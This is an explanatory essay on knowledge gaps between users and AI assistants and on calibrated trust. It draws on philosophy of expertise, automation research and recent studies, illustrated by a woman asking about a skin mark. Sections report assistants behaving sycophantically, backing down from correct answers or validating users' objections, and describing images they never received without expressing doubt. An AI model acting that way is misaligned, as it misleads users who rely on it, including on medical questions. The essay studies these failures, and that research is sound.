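# Knowledge gaps between people and AI systems, and calibrated trust as a safety goal

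## Who knows what, and what it means to trust an AI system

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is for the task at hand. The idea comes from research on pilots, plant operators and others who work with automated machinery. Writers on AI ethics and safety have since applied it to assistants that answer questions on almost any subject. It matters for these assistants because of epistemic asymmetry, a difference in what two parties know or can find out. Either the user or the AI system can be better informed, and often each is better informed about different things.

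Suppose a woman photographs a dark mark on her forearm and asks an AI assistant whether it is harmless. The assistant is multimodal, meaning it takes in or produces more than one kind of data, here a picture and text. It replies that the mark looks like an ordinary mole and needs no attention. Four gaps in knowledge affect what she should do with this reply.

The assistant can draw on far more medical knowledge than she can. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that large language models, the kind of system behind most current assistants, store a vast amount of information in their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a question can retrieve it. But she knows, and the assistant doesn't, that the mark appeared last spring and has grown since, and that her father had melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The photograph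 shows none of this, and she may well not mention it, because knowing which facts matter to a diagnosis is itself medical knowledge.

She also does not know how often the assistant is right about photographs like hers, taken indoors on a phone. The company that built it may have test results that would help. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that developers know things users do not about how an assistant works and which safety checks it has been through. Finally, neither she nor the assistant can inspect how it produced the answer. If she asks for reasons, the assistant generates more text, which may or may not describe what led from the picture to the word "harmless".

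These gaps need different remedies. The assistant could learn the family history by asking a few questions. She could learn something about reliability from published test results, but they would not supply the family history or show how this particular answer arose.

### Depending on someone who knows more

She is asking because of the gap in medical knowledge, which is not in itself a defect. People live with such gaps all the time. The classic defence of doing so is *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), by the philosopher John Hardwig. He started from the many things he believed without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat was of a particular kind.

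Hardwig considered a layperson, B, who has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe some claim. B has not looked into the matter and may be unable to, cannot judge A's evidence, and may not even understand it. Hardwig held that B's belief is still rational. People in a complex culture collectively know far more than any one of them could check. If rational belief required evidence of one's own, they would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew, which he thought absurd. Experts depend on other experts in the same way. He described a physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting its data, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article.

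On this account, someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Hardwig applied this to medicine, arguing that a patient should not make his own diagnosis even when his doctors disagree, and even if he has read up a little beforehand.

*Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, a reply to Hardwig, rejects what it calls his "no-evidence thesis", the claim that someone who believes on testimony, as B does, has no evidence for the belief. The disagreement matters less here than it might seem, because Hardwig thought that most of his points would still hold as long as B's reasons depend on A's.

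Hardwig's argument does require B to have good reasons to think A has done the work. He admitted that this is hard for an outsider to establish. A layperson can spot only the more obvious quacks, and would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion that a doctor is incompetent. B can ask other doctors, but then B depends on them too. B can also ask whether A is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. These personal questions matter more when a layperson asks them than when a fellow expert does, because the expert could test A's arguments directly.

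Marchal and colleagues apply Hardwig's idea of dependence to AI systems and ask what would justify trust in the information they provide. The woman with the photograph has less evidence of reliability than Hardwig's patient. A doctor has a licence, a known course of training and colleagues who might notice mistakes, whereas an assistant's medical information could have come from almost anywhere. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a medical assistant fine-tuned (trained further) on a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss their ailments. Its advice might sound compelling but be unsafe, and the woman might not be able to tell it from good advice. Depending on an AI system can be as reasonable as depending on a doctor, but she lacks the grounds she needs for thinking that this system is reliable on this kind of question.

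### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, a user's willingness to depend on a system under uncertainty. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, so an observer can record it. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in a system that justify depending on it.

Much of this vocabulary goes back to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research from engineering, psychology and the study of organisations. They found that writers had defined trust as an expectation, an intention or a behaviour, and argued for keeping these apart because many other factors affect whether an attitude leads to action. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve goals in a situation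 of uncertainty and vulnerability. This attitude comes one step before willingness, the term preferred by many others, including Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*. Under either definition, trusting a system is different from acting on its output. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, note that researchers repeatedly confuse appropriate trust, another name for calibrated trust, with appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

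Trust also attaches to particular tasks. The woman might trust the assistant to name a houseplant and not to judge a mole. (Some philosophers hold that people can trust only other people and can merely rely on machines. The distinctions here do not depend on settling that.)

The skin mark example shows that trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. Suppose the assistant is the one that learned from the forum, so it does not deserve her trust. If she believes its answer but still keeps the dermatologist appointment her partner has already booked, she trusts the assistant without relying on it. If she doubts the answer but follows its advice to do nothing, because she is about to spend six weeks at sea with no doctor on board, she relies on it without trusting it. Now suppose the assistant is an excellent judge of moles, but she ignores it because an older version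 once got a rash badly wrong. The assistant is trustworthy, but she neither trusts it nor relies on it. Gabriel and colleagues expect mistakes of this last kind, because an update can change what an assistant can do while its users still judge it by the version they remember.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The word "calibrated" has two common uses in this field, and they are easy to mix up.

Machine-learning researchers apply the term "calibration" to a model's confidence. A model's confidence is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right, and the same holds at other levels. Confidence calibration is a property of the model and does not depend on who is using it.

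Calibrated trust describes the user's attitude to the system. The assistant might report 70 percent confidence that the mark is harmless, and be right in 70 percent of such cases, while the woman skips over the number and treats the answer as settled. Her trust is then uncalibrated even though the model's confidence is calibrated. Conversely, a dermatologist who has tried an assistant on several hundred photographs may know that it is wrong about one time in five and rely on it accordingly, even though it states every answer with complete certainty. Accurate confidence figures might help people trust a system to the right degree, but that depends on how people respond to them, which no test of the model alone can show. Marchal and colleagues use "calibrated" more loosely still, to describe how well AI systems fit human norms about knowledge.

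### From autopilots to assistants

Concern about people's trust in machines developed around accidents. Lee and See cite the pilots who left the autopilot in control of an Airbus A320 as it crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when a malfunctioning automated navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe the opposite failure, in which paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit.

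In 1987 Muir proposed a model of how trust between people and machines develops, aiming to calibrate users' trust in decision aids. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), a study of automated driving, credits Muir with the strictest form of this ideal, in which trust corresponds exactly to what a system can do and how it actually performs. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. The information helped calibrate people's confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

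In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley divided the failures into misuse, disuse and abuse, terms still in use. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it properly or biases their decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and they traced much of it to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours and the alarm goes off wrongly once in 1,000 hours, operators will hear about ten false alarms for every real one and learn to ignore it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate whatever they can with little thought for the people involved, leaving operators with whatever tasks remain. It can encourage both misuse and disuse, so a system's designers are partly responsible for its users' bad habits.

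Lee and See linked these failures to trust. They define calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. An unreliable controller warrants little trust, so more trust is not always better.

Gabriel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and Google Research, brought the idea into the ethics and safety of AI assistants. They distinguish competence trust, which is trust that an assistant can do what it is supposed to do, from alignment trust, which is trust that the assistant, or the company behind it, has the right motives and commitments towards the user. Too little trust forfeits the benefits of a capable system, while too much leads people to disclose private information, rely on an assistant where it is unsafe to do so, and become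 easier to manipulate. They argue that overtrust in competence may be particularly serious where users lack the expertise to challenge a recommendation, as when someone hands over the management of their finances. The comparison with aviation is weaker here, because pilots train on the aircraft they fly, whereas anyone can ask an assistant questions, on subjects that neither its makers nor its users chose in advance.

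Gabriel and colleagues argue that users cannot develop well-calibrated trust in an AI assistant unless its developers have worked to prevent accidental misalignment and understand which of its features give people a false picture of it. They rely mostly on argument, supported by other people's experiments. They acknowledge that most of those experiments took place in controlled settings and that the results need checking in ordinary use.

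### Two rates, and the question they raise

Trust is hard to observe, so many experiments look at what people do with advice. Two rates describe this behavior: how often a person accepts advice that is right, and how often the person rejects advice that is wrong. Rejecting right advice is called underreliance and lowers the first rate, while accepting wrong advice is called overreliance and lowers the second.

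Suppose an assistant assesses 100 photographs of skin marks and is right about 90 of them. A person who accepts every answer accepts all the right advice but rejects none of the wrong, and a person who rejects every answer does the opposite. A third person might accept 81 of the 90 right answers (90 percent) and reject 7 of the 10 wrong ones (70 percent). Both rates are needed, because the total number of times she followed the advice, 84 in 100, doesn't show whether the answers she rejected were the wrong ones. The two kinds of error also differ in their consequences. Rejecting a correct "harmless" leads to an unnecessary trip to the doctor, while accepting a mistaken one may give a melanoma months to grow.

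One way to protect her is to reduce the assistant's errors. Haritz and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because people who don't understand a perfectly safe system will either accept it blindly or reject it entirely, while persuading people to trust an unsafe system only gives them unjustified confidence. They do not test this argument. A sceptic could reply that blindly accepting a system that is almost always right does little damage, and that researchers would do better to work on the remaining errors. The disagreement is over whether safety work should aim for calibrated trust as well as correct outputs.

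## How users come to rely on answers they cannot check

The harm from an assistant's remaining errors depends partly on how many of them its users catch. The woman who photographed the mark on her forearm would have to wait to see a dermatologist, and perhaps pay a fee, to check the reply that it is an ordinary mole. She cannot judge the medicine, so she trusts the reply because it is clear and detailed and because earlier replies on other subjects turned out fine. She does nothing about the mark. If the reply was wrong, she may not find out for months, and by then she may have asked the assistant a hundred other questions.

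### The cost of checking

Some answers are quick to check. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that in March 2023 one of them asked both Google Search and ChatGPT for the date of the *Mona Lisa*. Google gave 1503 and ChatGPT gave 1802. Anyone in doubt could have looked up the date in a minute, and anyone who knew that Leonardo died in 1519 could have ruled out 1802 without looking it up.

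Other checks need knowledge, and extra time is little use without it. A tenant with no legal training who asks whether a clause in her lease is enforceable could spend a weekend reading statutes and still not know which apply, so in practice she has to pay a lawyer. Many questions people ask an assistant are like this, because people tend to ask about things they don't know. Some answers, though, are hard to find but easy to check, such as a crossword answer or, up to a point, a short computer program, which the user can run.

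*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses decision theory to describe how people choose between handing a task over and verifying the result. In this account, users settle for results that are good enough. As long as enough answers meet that standard, they change strategy only if they come to see the system as unreliable, either in general or for one kind of task. This saves them a lot of effort and may be the right choice, since checking an answer can be more trouble than the error it would prevent.

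In Hila's account, the trouble comes when everyone skips checking. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not checking, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if everyone had checked. Without shared norms about checking, the general standard for what people accept as established falls. Hila explains in theory how the effort of checking could lead sensible people to overrely on AI systems, but does not measure how often that happens.

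### Judging the source instead

Someone who cannot check an answer can still ask whether its source is reliable. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, posed this problem for a layperson who must choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert. Hardwig had described a layperson's trust as blind, but Goldman thought he had overlooked the reasons a layperson can have for preferring one expert to another. A layperson has little chance of settling the dispute directly. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper that argues for abandoning Goldman's problem, calls that approach "extremely unpromising" because experts' training gives them a large advantage.

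Goldman therefore listed five sources of evidence about the experts themselves: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He had human experts in mind. A chatbot's user has some access to all five, but mostly in a weaker form.

Goldman agreed with Hardwig that a layperson usually can't judge an expert's evidence, but suggested that she can still learn something from how experts debate. If one expert has a rebuttal for everything the other puts forward, and the other never manages to rebut anything, the first probably knows more. Goldman was much warier of speed and smoothness, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. A chatbot's answers arrive quickly and read smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so neither quality helps its user judge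 them. The user also has no rival expert to listen to. She can ask the assistant for the case against its own answer, or ask a second assistant to attack it, which gives her something like a debate between two systems of unknown reliability.

A second assistant might also simply agree with the first. Goldman gave a formal argument about when agreement of this kind should count. Let H be the claim that the mark is harmless, X the event that the first assistant calls it harmless, and Y the event that the second one does. The combined strength of the evidence for H is

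$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose the first assistant calls 90 percent of harmless marks harmless, but also 30 percent of dangerous ones. When it calls a mark harmless, the odds that the mark is harmless triple. If a second assistant has the same rates and makes its mistakes independently, its agreement triples the odds again, for a ninefold increase in total. If it repeats whatever the first one said, its agreement adds nothing. Goldman compared this to a guru whose followers believe everything he believes. A follower who agrees with the guru 80 percent of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, also adds no evidence.

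In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, chatbot users still face a practical problem. Developers train their assistants on large amounts of web text, much of it probably the same, and users cannot find out how far two assistants share their mistakes.

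Goldman sees credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award them certify that a trainee has mastered what they consider fundamental. An assistant's closest equivalent is its test results. These can be informative, but a high score on written medical questions does not show that a person or an AI system can assess indoor photographs taken on a phone.

Goldman thought information about interests was often easier for outsiders to get. He cited a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The user of an assistant can guess that the company behind it wants her to come back. But its commercial competitors have the same interest, and knowing this doesn't help her work out which answers to doubt. Similarly, Goldman argued that laypeople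 find it especially hard to detect biases that run through a whole field.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of all. He argued that laypeople can assess them because some statements are hard to judge when an expert makes them but easy to judge later. Almost nobody in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Likewise, a person who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that a repair worked.

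A user can keep this kind of record of an assistant's answers about recipes, travel directions and software settings, but it is less useful for judging what the assistant tells her about a mole. Goldman accepted that a layperson can infer that experts with proven records pass on their skill to the people they train, but an assistant's success with recipes gives her no comparable reason to expect success with photographs of skin. She can't compile the record she needs herself, but a developer or an independent tester could, using several thousand photographs with a confirmed diagnosis for each.

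Goldman's layperson has one advantage over someone who asks a single AI assistant, because she knows the experts disagree. The assistant's user gets only one answer, and nothing prompts the user to weigh up its source.

### When buyers cannot tell good systems from bad

The same ignorance affects which assistants people use. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe what can happen in a market where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His argument also applies to software. Suppose a good assistant costs its maker $10 a month to run and is worth $12 to a buyer, while a poor one costs $2 and is worth $3. Buyers know that half of the assistants on sale are poor, but not which half, so they will pay at most the average value, $7.50. At that price the makers of good assistants lose money on every sale, so they leave the market, even though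 they and their buyers would both have gained from a price between $10 and $12. Buyers then realise that only poor assistants remain and will pay no more than $3.

Makers of good products can distinguish themselves from the rest if they can prove their quality cheaply. The best publish their results, buyers become suspicious of those who don't, and the next best have to follow, until only the worst stay silent. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, explain why this process often stops partway. Sellers publish the favourable results, bury or delay the others, or make a product too complicated to compare with others. Erlei and colleagues add that users of AI systems often can't verify quality even after use, unlike someone who has driven a used car for a month.

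They tested how people choose in such a market. Participants did three kinds of task over ten rounds, including judging whether a hotel review was deceptive. In each round they could make the decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied whether the share of lemons among the ten was low, medium or high. Some participants had no information about the systems, while others could see each system's accuracy score. Another group, facing a high share of lemons, saw both the accuracy score and a data quality score, which represented how well a system would handle new cases.

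Participants without any information responded to the presence of lemons, but not enough. They delegated too little when lemons were rare, missing chances to do better, and too much when lemons were common, even where this hurt them. They learned only slightly from round to round.

The accuracy score helped participants avoid bad systems, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, although it shrank when lemons dominated the pool. Participants with the score chose better systems than those without it, but did not delegate more often. Participants with full information also avoided the lemons, but underused the good systems. They delegated only about 58 percent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and lost around 20 percent on average compared with delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest risk aversion as one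 possible reason.

The researchers fixed the share of bad systems, or lemons, so the experiment could not show them driving out good ones. It does support the part of Akerlof's argument about buyers, because participants made worse choices when quality was hidden. They relied on the systems too much in some cases and too little in others. The experiment also used true accuracy scores, but buyers can't assume that every seller reports them truthfully.

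### What people go by

Most users read one answer and form an impression of it rather than comparing many systems. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on how good these impressions are. It compares the model's confidence in its answers with the confidence people had in the same answers after reading its explanations.

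A language model has a kind of confidence that users normally don't see. When it answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each of the options A to D, and researchers in one study used the probability of the chosen option as its confidence. For short answers to trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". They then showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with the model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The multiple-choice questions covered subjects such as high school physics and world history, and the answers came from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2. The trivia answers came from a small version of GPT-4o.

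Steyvers and colleagues scored both kinds of confidence in two ways. Calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. If people give a group of answers an average 85 percent chance of being right, and 55 percent of them are, the error for that group is 30 percentage points. The overall score is a weighted average across groups. The second score, discrimination, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

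The participants were worse than the models both at estimating how accurate the answers were and at telling right answers from wrong ones. When they read the models' ordinary explanations, they consistently overestimated the answers' accuracy. Their discrimination scores were between 0.589 and 0.602, only a little better than guessing, while the models' own confidence scored between 0.746 and 0.781. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

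Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers selected them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Someone who had used ChatGPT for easier questions might reasonably have expected more. The choice of questions does not explain the poor discrimination, because that score depends only on how people ranked the answers, not on how high they rated them overall.

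In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to do so at three lengths. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. People sensibly gave lower ratings to answers that came with "I am not sure", but they also gave higher ratings to longer explanations. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical test favoured no difference between the two. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations at a shallow level and took length as a sign of accuracy.

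They also examined what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings from the second experiment in which the two happened to match. Both gaps were narrower among these ratings, so readers judged the answers more accurately. But when the same people chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, they were right no more often than before. They knew better when to doubt the model, but did not know enough to replace its answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33 percent of cases, while the model had been right in 39 percent of those cases.

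People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at judging the answers. With GPT-3.5, both groups had a calibration error of about 29 percentage points.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the models' explanations convey more confidence than the models have. One is that developers train assistants partly on people's choices between answers, and people tend to choose long, detailed ones. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the most probable next words are ones that support it. The models in the study are now old, and current ones answer such questions more accurately. Fewer errors would shrink the overestimate, but would not by themselves make the remaining errors easier to spot.

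Besides length, humanlike behavior and citations can also lead users to trust an answer. Heersmink and colleagues describe how early chatbots used the pronoun "I", paused for a few seconds as if thinking, and in ChatGPT's case produced replies word by word as if someone were typing. They argue that such features encourage some users to treat a chatbot as a kind of person and trust it more than they should, though they stress that users vary a great deal. Many assistants now also retrieve documents and cite them, which can reduce errors. But in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn of "legitimacy laundering", in which the documents make a conclusion seem authoritative even though the cited passages do not support it. A citation makes checking easier for readers who open the document, but readers who only see the citation may become more confident without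 having checked anything.

### Assistants that agree with their users

Users who doubt an answer can easily challenge it by telling the assistant that it is wrong, but this is an unreliable test because assistants sometimes back down from correct answers. One reason is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work on this. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found sycophancy across assistants trained on human preferences, and traced it partly to those preferences, because people sometimes favoured agreeable answers over accurate ones. Laban and colleagues (2024) found that models reversed their answers about 46 percent of the time after a simple "are you sure?", and became less accurate as a result.

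Alnasser and colleagues ran a more detailed version of this test on 14 models. They asked each model questions about health, law, finance and four other subjects, then challenged its answers with prepared objections that ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". The objections disputed the facts, the evidence, the model's competence or its right to give advice. In 85 percent of the 32,340 replies, the models validated the user by apologising, praising the objection or siding with the user in some other way. Yet they kept their original claim in 65 percent of all replies. Even when they explicitly apologised, they kept it more than half the time.

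The models varied widely in how often they backed down, from 0.8 percent of replies for GPT-5.2 to 40 percent for a small DeepSeek model. A user who sees an assistant change its answer may therefore be learning only about that model's habits, not about the original question. These figures depend on another language model, which sorted the replies. On whether a claim had survived the challenge, it agreed only moderately well with a human expert, about as well as two human experts agreed with each other. More usefully, when users challenged health advice, the models referred them in 57 percent of replies to an outside authority, such as a doctor, who could check it.

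The study recorded what models wrote but did not ask users how much they trusted the models. The evidence linking flattery to trust is therefore indirect and comes mainly from the human preferences that Sharma and colleagues examined. If people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one, agreement can make an answer more attractive without making it more likely to be right. But preferring an answer is different from being willing to depend on it, and experiments on users are needed to show how far preference leads to dependence.

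### Overrating one's own skill

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found that participants who overestimated their own performance relied too little on advice from an AI system. The 249 participants answered logical reasoning problems, each a short passage with a multiple-choice question, and received the system's advice on them. Those who overestimated themselves preferred their own answers and so missed advice that would have improved their results.

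He and colleagues also tried a tutorial that showed people the correct answers and explained why their own were wrong. Afterwards, people judged their own performance much more accurately. But those who had overrated themselves showed only limited improvement in how appropriately they relied on the system, and those who had underrated themselves got worse. The researchers suggest that learning they were better than they thought had given the second group an illusion of superiority over the AI.

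This experiment was done before chatbots were a common source of advice, and its tasks differ from judging the skin mark. Everyone in it could read the passage and reach an answer, so those who overrated themselves had an answer of their own to prefer to the advice. The woman with the photograph has no diagnosis of her own. Her overconfidence, if she has any, is more likely to be about her ability to recognise a bad answer. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who claimed to know a subject had almost no such ability.

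### How success builds reliance

Users eventually act on an answer or pass it on, and some may do so without checking it. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) present CoSLR, a tool they built to help researchers write systematic literature reviews, which are surveys of all the evidence on a question. Language models draft the research questions, search terms, summaries and report, and at certain stages the researcher must make a decision before the work can continue. After a short session with the tool, 22 of 63 students, researchers and professionals (about 35 percent) reported that they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking.

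Checking a summary properly means reading the paper, but the tool is meant to reduce how many papers people have to read. The checkpoints can make a user pause without getting her to read the paper. The figure comes from a survey of what people expected to do, and they might have been more careful with a review under their own name. It also doesn't establish overreliance, which would require knowing how many of the summaries were wrong. It is still notable because people gave these answers after only brief use of the tool.

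People are likely to rely on an AI system more the longer they use it. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a widening gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is independently warranted. In their account, each satisfactory answer makes the next one easier to accept, while severe errors are too rare to reduce reliance. The gap may first become visible in a high-stakes case. Their conceptual paper draws on other people's experiments but has no new data, and its graph of the widening gap is an illustration.

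In a hypothetical case, an assistant makes one severe error in every 500 answers, and a user asks it three questions a week, or 156 a year. She has about a 73 percent chance of getting no severe errors that year. If she would notice only half of them, she has about an 86 percent chance of noticing none. A year without a noticed error is some evidence that the assistant is reliable, because a really bad one would probably have made a severe error she noticed. But it barely helps her distinguish an assistant that makes a severe error once in 500 answers from one that does so once in 5,000, and that difference matters if her next question is about a possible melanoma.

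Her record of the assistant's answers is also likely to look better than it should. When she accepts the assistant's word that a mark is harmless, nobody examines the mark, and she counts the answer as a success unless something goes visibly wrong. If she had doubted the answer and seen a dermatologist, she would have found out whether it was right. So as she relies on the assistant more, she discovers fewer of its errors, and a growing share of the answers she counts as successes have never been checked.

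However, research cited by He and colleagues found that people who saw an AI system and a human forecaster make the same mistake lost confidence in the AI system more quickly. The operators whom Parasuraman and Riley described stopped heeding their alarms because they noticed every false one. Calibration debt is therefore most plausible for errors that stay hidden or surface late. People who catch an assistant in a serious mistake may well come to rely on it too little.

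## What images, audio and video add to the problem

The woman who asked about the mark on her forearm sent the assistant a photograph with her question, and she assumed the answer was based on it. But most marks on people's skin are harmless, so an assistant could reply "an ordinary mole" from the question alone and usually be right. She could not tell whether the reply depended on the photograph, and this would matter most if the mark were a melanoma.

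### How a system combines its inputs

A vision-language model takes in images or video as well as text and replies in words. As Chiatti, Bernardini and colleagues explain in *Mapping User Trust in Vision Language Models* (2025), a component called an encoder turns a picture into numbers that represent its visual features, and text goes through a similar process. The encoder processes video frame by frame, and the model then combines the results. Developers train these models on huge numbers of captioned pictures. In one common method, they adjust the model until a picture and its caption produce similar numbers, while a picture and an unrelated caption produce different ones. Early models kept pictures and text in separate branches, but recent ones often process them together in a single encoder.

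The model produces its answer from this mixture, so there is no separate conclusion about the photograph for the user to look up. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user who wants to know what a model would conclude from the photograph alone has to ask it again with only the photograph. This produces a new answer but doesn't reveal how the model arrived at the old one.

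Earlier research has found that networks trained on several kinds of data often come to depend on whichever kind is easiest to learn from, and can end up less accurate than a network that uses only the best kind. In vision-language models, the easiest is often text. A model trained on millions of sentences about bananas can say that the bananas in a photograph are yellow without using the photograph, and will be wrong only when they are green.

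Researchers can test for this by removing the picture. *Mirage Probes*, a paper on detecting the problem from a model's internal workings, sets out the comparison formally. For a model $M$, a picture $x$ and a question $q$, there are two responses to compare:

$$r^{\text{img}} = M(x, q), \qquad r^{\emptyset} = M(\emptyset, q)$$

If a model describes the same things with and without a picture, the picture probably made little difference. This evidence is indirect, because the model might use the picture and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats the comparison as a proxy for whether the model used the picture, which nobody can observe from the output alone. An ordinary user has even less evidence, since she normally gets only one of these responses.

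### Answers about pictures that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models without the pictures. The questions covered 20 categories, including medicine, art and geography. One asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The researchers counted a "mirage" whenever a model described the missing picture without expressing doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60 percent of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind that testers often use, most models did it 90 to 100 percent of the time.

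The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image that it hadn't been given, including a skin photograph taken by the user, and repeated each request 200 times. Many replies reported nothing abnormal or gave no diagnosis, but overall more replies named a disease, and melanoma was among the diseases named most often. If the woman's photograph failed to upload, she might therefore get an alarming or a reassuring answer about a picture the assistant never received. An alarming answer would at least send her to a doctor, who would discover the mistake.

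Missing images are probably rare, but the same behavior could affect answers about images the model does receive. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of image and video understanding, with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their original accuracy on average. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it did better than the large multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It had learned patterns in the questions, and it produced plausible explanations of X-rays it could not process.

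These findings make test results a weaker guide to how well an assistant interprets pictures. However, the figure of 70 to 80 percent makes no allowance for lucky guesses. One of the six tests consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, and random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scored 75 percent with the scans would therefore seem to keep two-thirds of its accuracy without them, even if it had learned nothing from the wording.

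Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture. On a microscopy test, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5 percent to 15.4 percent. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had removed the questions that were easiest to guess. But the model scored below the 20 percent or so expected from random guessing with five answer choices. This may be because it often gave the same wrong answer with the picture as it had without it.

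The researchers do not claim that models never use pictures, and they did not measure how often an assistant ignores a photograph it is given. Developers have since replaced the 2025 models that the researchers tested. Newer models are not necessarily better, because the newest version of a model in the study sometimes had a higher mirage rate than older versions.

A user who has doubts might ask the same question several times to see whether the answer changes. Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy (2025), in *FESTA*, explain why this can mislead her. A model that ignores its picture or recording may give the same wrong answer every time, and its consistency looks like confidence. Their method therefore also asks questions that ought to change the answer. Suppose a model says that a cat in a photograph is to the left of a car. Turning the photograph grey or rewording the question should make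 no difference, but asking whether the cat is to the right of the car should. The method adds up the two kinds of failure:

$$U = -\log P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{equivalent question}) - \log P(\text{changed answer} \mid \text{opposite question})$$

If a model answers "yes" 95 percent of the time to both versions, it looks very consistent, and the first term is only 0.05 (using natural logarithms). But the second term is 3.0, because the model rarely changes its answer when it should. A model that correctly changes its answer 95 percent of the time scores 0.1 in total.

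Bhattacharya and colleagues also applied the method to sound, asking about the order, length and number of events in a recording. Their method improved the detection of wrong answers over earlier methods by about 33 percent for models that process images and 30 percent for those that process audio. The questions were multiple-choice and had clear opposites. An opposite question about a cat and a car is easy to think of, but to ask the opposite of her question, the woman would need a photograph of a mark like hers that differed only in being dangerous.

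### Errors that viewers miss

A user who can see the picture can compare the answer with it, an advantage that users of text-only assistants lack. Little research exists on how well people do this. Chiatti and colleagues surveyed 43 papers on trust in vision-language models and found that only a few involved users.

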